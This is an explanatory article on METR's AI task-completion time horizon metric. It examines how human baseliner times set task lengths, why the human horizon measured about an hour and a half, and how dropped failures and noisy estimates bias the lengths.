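# Do humans have a measurable task-completion time horizon?

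## What is a task-completion time horizon, and where does human time enter it?

A task-completion time horizon measures what an AI system can do in terms of human working time. A system's 50% horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI systems on 170 tasks, most of them in software. The systems' horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to about 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 model, and the longest horizon of any available system doubled roughly every seven months over that period.

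Human time is an appealing unit because it stays the same when the tests change. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, usually give a percentage, and percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly because new systems soon reach the top score. People outside the field can understand an hour of skilled work, and the same unit can describe both GPT-2 and a system thousands of times more capable.

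METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. Systems also often complete tasks longer than their horizon and fail shorter ones, so the horizon is not "the longest task that the model can complete", a phrase from Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures.

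Because time horizons are measured in human time, one would expect people to have them too, so that someone with eight hours could complete eight-hour tasks. Whether they can depends on how METR builds the scale.

### From the stopwatch to the curve

METR first pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt each task while it times them. For most of the longer tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners. A program scores each attempt, which succeeds if it reaches a target score.

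METR then calculates the task length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task length is the cube root of 8, or 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest person pulls it up. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts AI performance better. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer.

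An AI agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study; METR now launches six runs per task. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance, which for most tasks is the same target that the baseliners had to hit.

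Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task length, which the human times have already fixed. The fit estimates the other two quantities separately for each agent: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% point by construction.

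Take an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, using natural logarithms.

- At 30 minutes, log 2 − log 0.5 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.832, and σ(0.832) is about 0.70.
- At 2 hours the two logarithms cancel, and the probability is 0.50.
- At 8 hours, log 2 − log 8 is −1.386, the product is −0.832, and the probability is about 0.30.

So this "two-hour" agent completes seven in ten half-hour tasks and three in ten eight-hour tasks. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so for a given β they depend only on the ratio of the horizon h to the task length t. With β = 0.6, every fourfold increase in task length divides the odds by 4^0.6, or about 2.3.

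The same curve yields horizons at other levels of reliability. The example agent reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Real systems have had steeper curves. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which by the formula puts β between about 0.8 and 1. But the curve has only two free numbers per agent, so it cannot fit its top and bottom independently. As a result, according to the METR note, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on tasks it mostly fails.

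Many tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each task from a family of n therefore gets a weight of 1/√n in the fit, so that large families do not dominate it.

The probability in the formula is an average over dissimilar tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance at a given length therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

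### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This holds fairly well over the whole range. When Kwa and colleagues regressed their models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.80, meaning that human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation.

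The straight-line relationship holds less well in the middle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a spline, a curve that does not have to be straight. The fitted difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

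How people spend their time on short tasks may be part of the explanation. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two such tasks can therefore differ in length for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

### The tasks

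The 170 original tasks came from three sets, which differ in who supplied the human times and how.

| Task set | Tasks | Length in human time | Source of the times | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors, with researchers' estimates for 21 tasks | Write a script that converts data from one format to another |
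| RE-Bench | 7 | Fixed at 8 hours | Outside contractors with an 8-hour limit | Make a model-training script run faster without changing its behaviour |

METR wrote the very short SWAA tasks because early models such as GPT-2 failed all longer ones and would otherwise have had no horizon. Each task is a single step, such as choosing a file, routing a request, filling in one word of code or doing a sum. The usual timing set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, so staff did the tasks on a purpose-built web page that stopped the clock as soon as they answered.

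HCAST covers a broad middle range of task lengths, with tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The curve can be fitted because HCAST includes both tasks that current systems nearly always solve and tasks that they rarely solve.

RE-Bench consists of open-ended research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR gave people eight hours to score as high as they could, rather than timing how long they took to reach a target. Each task's length is defined as eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Unless they all scored the same, some of them scored below that average. They also had access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the pass mark.

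In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed timed attempts on only 5 of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates based on judgement.

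Changing the tasks also changed the estimated time horizons. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were wide.

### The people behind the scale

The contractors who attempted HCAST and RE-Bench tasks are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and the software engineers have somewhat more. Most of the contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match people to tasks in their field, but Kwa and colleagues say the matching is imperfect.

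The baseliners know their trade, but they have not seen the task before and do not know the codebase or the history behind it. METR picks tasks that need little such context, but the people in the 50 recordings still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

The gap is far larger on ordinary work. METR gave outside baseliners several real issues from one of its own code repositories, and they needed 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes. AI systems' success rates on these issues were consistent with the baseliners' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

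Skill has the opposite effect. The baseliners are probably better than the average software engineer, which shortens the task lengths, and a leading engineer at an AI company would be faster still. The human time for a task depends on who is timed and how much background they have, so a different group would give every AI system a different horizon.

### Where AI systems stand, and what happens to human failures

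In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on reporting by The Decoder. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, and estimating a horizon reliably requires many tasks of about that length, including many that the system fails.

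*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since extended the tests. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. This description of the update comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

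All these figures depend on treating human failures differently from AI failures. Suppose an AI agent and a human baseliner both fail the same six-hour task. The agent's failure lowers its success rate and so its horizon. The baseliner's failure is left out, because the task's length comes only from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues list 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and count 286 as successes. The other 272 don't affect any task's length.

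Human results were used to select the tasks as well as to time them. METR confirmed that each task in the suite had been completed by at least one person, though any given AI system can't do many of them. It also removed five of the 71 draft SWAA tasks because more than one baseliner had failed them.

METR left out the failures because many seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or the payment scheme, but the omission probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. It also means that the standard procedure doesn't measure how often people succeed. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the baseliners' successes and failures with the formula they use for AI systems, they estimated a horizon of about an hour and a half for people who could earn pay for up to eight hours on a task.

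## What horizon do human baseliners get when they are scored like an AI system?

Human baseliners get a time horizon of about an hour and a half when they are scored like an AI system. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight hours, because the baseliners could be paid for up to eight hours on a single task.

That expectation follows from how METR defines task length. When completion times are log-normal, their geometric mean is also their median, the time by which half of the people have finished. If people get eight hours for an eight-hour task, half of them should finish in time, a 50% success rate. On a four-hour task they would have twice the typical time, so more than half should succeed. Their horizon would therefore be eight hours, and in general people given x hours would have a horizon of x hours.

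The argument assumes that everyone would finish if they kept going, but some people can't do a given task at all, and others stop early. Both groups lower the success rate on eight-hour tasks, which moves the 50% point to shorter tasks. A human horizon somewhat below eight hours is therefore unsurprising, but the measured horizon was less than a fifth of the time people could have spent.

Other estimates are close to this one. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the paper's authors, put the human horizon at around one hour in a series of posts when the paper appeared. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a later online reanalysis, calculates 98 minutes from the curve METR fitted to the human results. These two estimates are much closer to each other than to eight hours.

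The human horizon describes a group rather than an individual. METR can fit a curve to a single AI agent because the agent attempts the whole suite, but no baseliner attempted anything close to that many tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that METR collected 563 attempts from 140 people for HCAST, or about four each. The human horizon is thus the task length at which an average attempt, by someone METR judged suitable, had a 50% chance of success. Some of the 140 would have had longer individual horizons and some shorter, but four attempts each are too few to tell them apart.

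### Attempts and successes

People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. That rate is partly due to task selection, because METR had already dropped five draft tasks that more than one person failed. Keeping those five would have lowered the short end of the human curve, but it would probably have moved the 50% point much less, since that point lies at tasks hundreds of times longer.

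Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on the longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench. Their appendix also gives 286 successes in about 460 attempts (62%), which seems to cover HCAST alone. Both counts can be right only if none of the roughly 100 RE-Bench attempts counted as a success. That is plausible, because people worked on RE-Bench tasks for a fixed time and did not stop at a target score. If so, 62% is the better guide to how often people finished a task they set out to finish.

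Each percentage averages over tasks of a minute and tasks of many hours, so neither is a horizon. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, read METR's chart as showing success rates of nearly 100% on four-second tasks and about 50% on one-hour tasks. On the longest tasks, the rate was often below 50%.

The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. Tasks that take seconds account for almost none of that time, so the longer attempts averaged about four and a half hours. We cannot tell from the total how long the failed attempts lasted, but many people evidently spent half a working day or more on a task.

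### What METR paid people to do

Pay incentives explain many of the failures. According to Witkin, who draws on METR's description of HCAST, baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Baseliners who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest to succeed received a further bonus of their full hourly rate times the same average.

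A baseliner who is paid $100 an hour and works at the average pace gets a success bonus of $50 for every hour spent on a task, but only if the attempt succeeds. The expected bonus is therefore $45 an hour on a task with a 90% chance of success and $10 an hour on one with a 20% chance. Base pay is the same in both cases, so a baseliner who doubts that a task will work out can expect to earn more by switching to an easier one. The speed bonus adds to this incentive. Someone who has spent three hours on a task that others finish in two has already lost that bonus and can win one only by starting another task.

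One of the METR researchers behind the paper, answering a reader's question online, said that baseliners very often realised a task would take too long, gave up, and went after speed bonuses on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues add that the scheme also rewarded quick guesses, and that they encouraged baseliners to drop tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time.

This made sense for METR's purpose, which required the times of successful attempts. At $50 to $100 an hour, 2,529 hours of work cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses, and long failed attempts used up that money without yielding a time. But moving people off hard tasks also lowers their success rate on those tasks, and a human horizon depends on that rate. The METR researcher described the effect on task lengths as somewhat worrying and the effect on the human horizon as much more so. For that reason, METR does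 not claim the human horizon as a result. METR also notes in the caption to its chart of the human results that the figure is "not directly comparable" to the horizons of AI models.

Witkin has a different objection to the pay, which is that the average baseliner would earn more by working slowly and collecting the hourly rate, because only one person per task gets the speed bonus. That would be true of someone with no other tasks to do. When other tasks are available, working slowly earns the same hourly rate as moving on to the next task, and it delays the next success bonus. Some people may have worked slowly on tasks they expected to finish, but the early exits METR saw suggest that the incentive to move on was often stronger.

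### Failures that had little to do with pay

Kwa and colleagues also list lack of expertise, interruption and boredom among the causes. In a passage Witkin quotes, the HCAST team acknowledged that some tasks were "only loosely aligned" with a baseliner's expertise.

In METR's trial on its own code, baseliners lacked background. They had questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method for estimating uncertainty). One baseliner worked on an issue for 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, because the solution still needed changes before METR could use it. A maintainer had solved the same issue in 20 minutes. The benchmark tasks need less background, but baseliners probably had a milder form of the same problem there.

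Some failures came from the time limit. Pay stopped at eight hours, so a person who needed ten hours counts as a failure, just like a person who would never have finished.

How much each cause contributed is unclear. Kwa and colleagues write only that "a substantial fraction" of human failures seemed to have causes that do not apply to AI models. They give this as their principled reason for excluding failures when calculating task lengths. Their practical reason is that they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with the time spent.

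### Which failures should count

Scoring people like an AI system should mean treating their failures the way METR already treats the same kinds of failure in AI agents. Most human failures have a rough counterpart among AI agents.

| Why a person failed | Closest AI equivalent | What METR does with the AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Left for a task with better bonus prospects | Abandons the task partway, with nowhere else to go | Counts a failure |
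| Lacked the expertise | Lacks the knowledge or skill | Counts a failure |
| Guessed | Submits an answer without checking it | Counts a failure |
| Was interrupted | The software that runs the task breaks down | Restarts the run |
| Reached the eight-hour pay limit | Reaches its limit on time or on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Checks that the agent had enough tokens |

Interruptions are the easiest case. According to METR's page on its measurements, its task-running infrastructure often breaks, and staff then restart the runs. If a phone call ended a person's attempt, dropping that attempt would be the fair equivalent.

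The time limit is less clear. Kwa and colleagues gave most of their models enough tokens for success rates to level off well before the budget ran out, so a larger budget would have changed little. People stopped earning at eight hours whether or not their success rate had levelled off. This hardly matters on tasks of an hour or two, since nearly everyone who can do the task will have finished, but on tasks of six or eight hours, some people who would have succeeded with more time are counted as failures.

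Whether a lack of expertise should count depends on what the horizon is meant to measure. In the podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan (2026) pointed out a problem with timing only those who succeed. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but the equation still seems harder because far fewer people can solve it. David Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper, answered that METR wants to set aside how much expertise a task demands and measure something closer to the number of actions it requires.

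On that view, when a web developer fails a cryptography task, the failure shows that METR chose the wrong person. It is weak evidence of how long a task people can complete, so there is a good case for leaving it out. But METR makes no such allowance for AI systems. Each agent attempts every task, and gaps in its knowledge count against it. This lowers AI systems' scores less than it would lower a person's, because they know tools and techniques across many fields. Rein also told Filan that a failure by someone with reasonable expertise is evidence that the task is hard. He would like to use such failures, but he thinks METR would need more people to attempt each task.

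Quitting is the hardest case, because AI systems quit too. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and sorted them by cause. They classed 16 as premature abandonment, meaning that the agent stopped partway and submitted nonsense or a solution it had not checked. Seven of the others came from faulty reasoning, six from poor plans or the wrong tools, two from repeating an action that kept failing, and one from something else. An older model, GPT-4, abandoned the task in 8 of 31 failures. o1 may have quit more often because the tasks it failed were harder, or because of a quirk of the model. Both systems are now old and the samples are small, so the proportions are weak evidence about current agents. METR counted all of these runs as failures, whatever the cause.

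Consistent scoring therefore can't exclude every attempt that a human quit. Suppose two people each leave a debugging task after two hours. One has run out of ideas and would have got no further by evening. That attempt should count as a failure, since many of o1's failures are of the same kind. The other was making progress but left because a bonus was easier to earn on another task. Leaving for that reason doesn't show a limit on the person's ability, and an AI agent has no comparable reason to leave, since METR offers it no pay and no other task.

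Many real quits fall between these two. A baseliner who quits because the task looks too long may well be right, and then the quit is evidence that the task is long for that person. METR's reviewers sometimes saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability, but they could not say how this had affected the times of those who succeeded.

METR also puts more work into getting good performance from AI systems than from people. Before a full evaluation, it tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold to suit it and makes changes to remove "spurious failures". This took two to three weeks of an engineer's time each for o1 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues still describe their AI results as a reasonable lower bound, because more work might improve performance. METR made no similar effort to find the pay and matching that would bring out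 people's best performance on long tasks, since it was not trying to measure their success rate. By the standard METR applies to its AI results, the hour and a half is also a lower bound.

### Has AI overtaken people?

Some readers took the figure at face value and concluded that AI systems had passed human performance. Kwa and colleagues themselves noted that, on their trend, the best models would pass the human figure of an hour and a half in under seven months. This happened about one month later, in April 2025, when METR added o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes. METR added GPT-5, with 137 minutes, in August. For Claude Opus 4.5, added that December, METR (2026) estimates 4 hours 49 minutes, and even the lower end of the 95% interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, is above the human figure. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is about ten times the human figure.

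Raw success rates, which involve no fitted curve, support the same conclusion. On HCAST tasks, o3 had an average success rate of 65% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58%, compared with roughly 62% for the baseliners. People and agents did not attempt the same mix of tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, by the spring of 2025 the best agents were completing HCAST tasks about as often as METR's baseliners.

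*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* builds on this by comparing AI systems directly with the human results, flawed as those are, instead of requiring a fixed 50% success rate. If people fail more than half of very long tasks, it would make little sense to call an AI system less than human for failing half of them. The post also accepts that an AI system that matches METR's baseliners does not necessarily match engineers who have a proper incentive to finish.

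Under METR's scoring and pay, current AI systems complete these tasks more reliably than a mixed group of contractors did at the task length where the contractors succeeded half the time. Human success falls more gradually than AI success as tasks get longer, so this does not mean the systems outperform people at every length. The results also don't show how an agent would compare with a specialist who is strongly motivated to keep working until the task is done.

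### Were the baseliners simply not good enough?

Others blamed the baseliners. One online commenter argued that METR's recruits could not do long tasks, and that people who can are busy with advanced research or well-paid work in finance. Witkin makes the broader criticism that METR found its baseliners mainly through its staff's professional contacts, had around three successful attempts per task, and often timed people who lacked the relevant expertise.

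The commenter's version goes too far, because an hour and a half is a strange limit for the stamina of experienced professionals. Witkin's point about expertise is much stronger. He supports it by quoting the HCAST team's remark that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employer are very confident they can do. Workplaces avoid many mismatches between people and tasks before anyone starts. METR's matching did this less well, so the baseliners' success rate reflects failures that would seldom occur in an ordinary job.

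Better-matched people would not necessarily have a much longer horizon. More of them would succeed, which would lengthen it, but they would also work faster, so METR would rate the same tasks as shorter, which would reduce it. In an example from Witkin, a task that takes a typical baseliner five hours might take an engineer with the right background one hour. If the task's length were based on the specialist's own time, a specialist who completed it every time would have shown reliability on a one-hour task. METR repeated its analysis using only the baseliners whose ability it was most confident in, and the results for AI systems stayed much the same, but this does not show how long those baseliners' own horizon would be.

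### How much of the figure is an artefact?

Many readers accepted METR's own explanation that its data collection method made the figure too low. Ho relied on it in arguing that AI systems with one-hour horizons had not taken over most one-hour tasks, partly because a 50% success rate is too low for most work. One objection is that people also fail about half of METR's one-hour tasks. Ho granted that the objection has some merit, but set it aside because so many of the human failures came from boredom, interruptions, missing expertise and the pay.

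The explanation is right about the direction of the error. METR's researchers have held to it since the paper appeared, and METR repeated in its 2026 note that baseliners "often failed for non-relevant reasons". But the explanation doesn't establish the size of the error, which matters for an argument like Ho's. If an unknown share of the human failures is spurious, the data cannot show whether people are reliable on one-hour tasks.

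*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a human success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks from the fitted curve, and the same curve gives about 30% on eight-hour tasks. For people to have the eight-hour horizon that METR expected, the eight-hour rate would have to be 50%. If the task lengths stay as they are, about 20 of the 70 failures in every 100 attempts would have to be ones that better pay, better matching or fewer interruptions would have turned into successes.

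That is fewer than three failures in ten, which is plausible given how many tasks baseliners left for better-paid ones. To claim that people can reliably complete a full day's task, with 90 of the 100 attempts succeeding, 60 of the 70 failures would have to be spurious. Only ten people could then have failed because they guessed wrong, ran out of ideas or were too slow.

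## Do dropped failures make long tasks look shorter than they are?

Dropping failures makes the tasks that METR timed look shorter than they are. METR calculates their lengths from only the successful human attempts. This leaves the slowest people out of the average, so a task that many people fail ends up with too short a length. Many of the longest tasks have no timed attempts, and METR's estimates for those are probably too long on average.

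### What a failed attempt shows

If someone works on a task for eight hours and stops because they have reached the limit on paid time, we know only that they would have needed more than eight hours to finish. Statisticians call such an attempt censored because it gives only a minimum for the time needed. If someone leaves after two hours for a better-paid task, that attempt is also censored, with a minimum of two hours.

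Leaving out censored attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. In a made-up case, four people would need 3, 6, 11 and 20 hours to finish a task, a geometric mean of 7.9 hours. Under an eight-hour limit, only the first two finish. The geometric mean of their times is 4.2 hours, so the recorded length is about half the true one.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an online critique, gives a more extreme example. One task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. Under an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both get a recorded length of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the median time would be 5.5 hours for the first task and more than 50 hours for the second. METR's calculation of task length ignores the success rates, which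 are 78% for the first task and 7% for the second.

### A worked example

In this example, completion times are log-normal with a spread of 0.7 in natural-log units, so about two thirds of people take between half and twice the median time. Everyone has eight hours, nobody quits early, and everyone would finish if given enough time. The numbers are illustrative, not from METR's data.

If the true median is m hours, the share of people who finish in time is Φ(z), where z = (ln 8 − ln m)/0.7 and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The geometric mean of the successful times is

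m × exp(−0.7 × φ(z)/Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For an eight-hour task, z is 0, φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5. The exponential is then 0.57, which gives a recorded length of 4.6 hours.

| True median | Success rate | Recorded length | Recorded length as a share of the true median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours | 96% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours | 82% |
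| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours | 57% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.5 hours | 35% |

People succeed half the time on the task whose true length is eight hours, so their 50% horizon is eight hours, the same as their time limit. The recorded length of that task is only 4.6 hours, so using recorded lengths gives a horizon of 4.6 hours for the same performance.

The recorded lengths also differ little among the longest tasks. The recorded length of a 16-hour task is less than an hour longer than that of an 8-hour task, and no recorded length can exceed eight hours because no successful attempt lasted longer than that.

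The time limit alone doesn't explain why METR measured a human horizon of only an hour and a half. The spread would have to be about 2.1 to bring the example's 4.6 hours down to 1.5, so a third of people would take either more than eight times the median or less than an eighth of it. People's times on METR's tasks vary much less than that. Early exits are a better explanation. If everyone in the example stopped after 2.6 hours instead of eight, the recorded horizon would be 1.5 hours. The horizon on the true scale would then be 2.6 hours, so correcting the task lengths would still not give the eight hours METR expected.

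### What METR concedes

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks often have a human success rate below 50%, and that they are less confident in the lengths of these tasks, which may be underestimates. In the worked example, a task that fewer than half of people finish has a recorded length below 57% of its true length. They add that the bias matters most if people failed for reasons that also affect AI systems, such as having to guess. They conclude that they may be underestimating how fast AI systems are improving.

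In its January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR accepts that survival analysis would give longer estimates of task length. Survival analysis handles data in which some waiting times are cut short, as when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Here it would find the median time that makes all the attempts, including the failures, most probable. A person who finished in three hours counts as evidence for a time of three hours, and a person who stopped at eight counts as evidence for any time above eight. For the four people, with the spread set at 0.7, this gives a median of about 7.6 hours, which is close to the true 7.9 and far from the recorded 4.2.

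Survival analysis assumes that people who stopped would otherwise have progressed like those who kept working. This is reasonable for someone who reached the pay limit, but less so for someone who left because they were stuck and so probably needed longer than the others, or might never have finished. The method would therefore still make some hard tasks look too short, though by less than dropping the failures does. METR has not made this correction in its published horizons. In March 2026 it listed allowing for human failures among the changes that would need a different statistical model.

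Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would not solve the problem either. METR expects this change to produce a 25% increase, close to the 28% gap between the two averages for a log-normal distribution with a spread of 0.7, but that gap applies only when everyone finishes. On the eight-hour task in the example, the ordinary average of the successful times is 4.9 hours, compared with a geometric mean of 4.6, because the slow times that would raise it are missing.

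### Tasks that nobody timed

For some tasks, METR had no human times or judged them unusable, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so researchers estimated the tasks' lengths. They did this for about one task in eight in the original study and, according to Fithian, for 29% of the current suite, or about 66 tasks.

The gap is widest among the longest tasks. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite, and now has them for 5 of 31.

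Even those five lengths may not have been measured. The current suite contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and METR sets the length of each at eight hours. If these are the same five tasks, no task of eight hours or more has a length based on timing people until they finished. That would be unsurprising, since pay stopped at eight hours.

Kwa and colleagues based their estimates on sources such as the lengths of similar tasks and of quality-assurance runs, which are test attempts made under looser conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes this process for a task that no baseliner completed. The contributor had to recruit a tester, whose reported hours were METR's main source for the task's length. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but distrusts the arrangement because it rewards exaggeration. METR also lists the easy version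 of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Whether a long task's length is measured or estimated depends partly on luck. Fithian says four attempts per task is typical, and with four attempts there is about a 50% chance that nobody finishes the 16-hour task in the worked example. If one person finishes it, the recorded length will be under eight hours, probably around 5.5. If nobody does, an expert estimates the length, possibly at close to 16 hours. METR could therefore record lengths nearly a factor of three apart for two equally long tasks.

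These estimates made little difference to METR's early results. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* includes a reanalysis that leaves out every task with an estimated length, and the trend in AI horizons barely changed. One likely reason is that most of these tasks were so hard that no AI system solved them. When a system with a one-hour horizon fails a task, the fitted curve is almost the same whether the task is 10 or 20 hours long. But the best systems now have estimated horizons of 12 hours or more, so the lengths of these tasks matter a great deal. METR's January note credits Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, with the related warning that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also misjudge how much AI progress accelerated in 2025.

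### How noisy the lengths are

Task lengths also contain random error, because people differ in speed and METR usually has only a few successful times per task. In its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR measured this error by comparing successful times on tasks that several people had finished. It found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The spread was 0.78 in natural-log units, close to the 0.7 in the worked example. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the spread to 0.45, which would put 80% of estimated task lengths within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

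The true spread is probably larger than 0.78 because METR calculated it from successful attempts only. In the worked example, the successful times on the eight-hour task have a spread of 0.42, compared with 0.7 among all the people.

The estimates are noisier than the measurements. METR compared the two on tasks that were estimated first and timed with humans later, and found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured times, a spread of 1.05. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that on some tasks only 60% were within a factor of three, which would imply a spread of about 1.3. He said this in a reply to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), an independent reanalysis.

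According to the March note, most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, whereas Kwa and colleagues expect long tasks to be underestimated. The note argues that when lengths contain random error, many tasks are at the top of the list because their lengths were overestimated. Most tasks of eight hours or more have estimated lengths, so the pay limit did not reduce those lengths. Both claims can therefore be right, with the lengths of timed tasks of a few hours too short and those of estimated tasks of a day or more too long.

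METR tried two corrections. The first capped every task length at eight hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by 10 to 15%. The second was SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR added extra random error to the task lengths, refitted the curves on 200 such datasets for each level of added error, and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extrapolated that trend back to estimate the horizons with no error in the task lengths.

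SIMEX lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Across several versions of METR's usual model, the reduction was 25 to 40%. The uncertainty is very large, since adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The error made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5.

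Random error affects the strongest systems most because it flattens the fitted curve. A system that completes most of the suite has its 50% point near the longest tasks, where few results constrain the curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. When METR gave all systems the same slope, SIMEX reduced the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by only 6%, though the shared-slope model already gave a shorter horizon before the correction.

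The independent reanalyses don't correct for this error. Fithian assumes the human times are well measured. Moss also treats the times as known, and warns that this makes his margins of error too narrow and that the effect "could be a big deal". He worked from a published table with one average time per task, which doesn't include how much people's times varied.

Moss's 80% horizons show how much the treatment of noise can matter. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, which include some unusually hard ones. The model uses a single spread for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, so it treats errors in the estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty. The statistician who replied to Moss had built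 a similar model that handled timed and estimated tasks separately, and his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's.

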